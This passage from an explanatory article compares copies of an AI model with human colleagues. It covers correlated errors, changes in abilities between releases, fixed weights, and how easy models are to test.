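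The contrast between copies of a model and human reviewers is less sharp in practice. Copies of a model can give different answers to the same question because their output is partly random. Human reviewers aren't independent either, since they have often had the same training, and adding more witnesses doesn't help when they all see the same optical illusion. But people can usually find a colleague with a different background, while switching to another company's model may help less than you would expect. The six Google and OpenAI models that Prunty and colleagues tested had ability profiles with very similar shapes.

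Copying also has an advantage, because a developer who fixes a weakness can fix it in every copy at once. No one can correct a common mistake across a profession that quickly. Patel also raised the possibility that copies doing different jobs might one day combine what they have learned, which people can't do with their minds. That could fill gaps in the model's abilities.

### A new profile with each release

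Learning what a colleague is good at takes time, but the knowledge stays useful for years. Similar knowledge about an AI can go out of date in months. Someone who had learned never to give Gemini 1.5 Flash algebra puzzles in pictures would have been wrong to apply that rule to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved nearly all of them.

A model's abilities can also decline, as when training in mathematics made Qwen worse at using software tools. A user who relies on a strength can't assume that the next version will keep it.

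A new employee can learn from a mistake by the next day, but a model's weights normally stay fixed between releases. Karpathy describes each conversation as starting again from the same point. Some systems keep written notes between sessions, which helps, but notes about a mistake don't replace the practice that would prevent it.

Human profiles are not as steady as this contrast suggests, since a child's best subtest often changes within a few years. AI is also easier to test, because a company can run thousands of questions on each new version before using it, and no job applicant would agree to answer that many. If the company includes examples of its own work in the test, it doesn't have to guess what the AI can do from what a person with similar scores could do.
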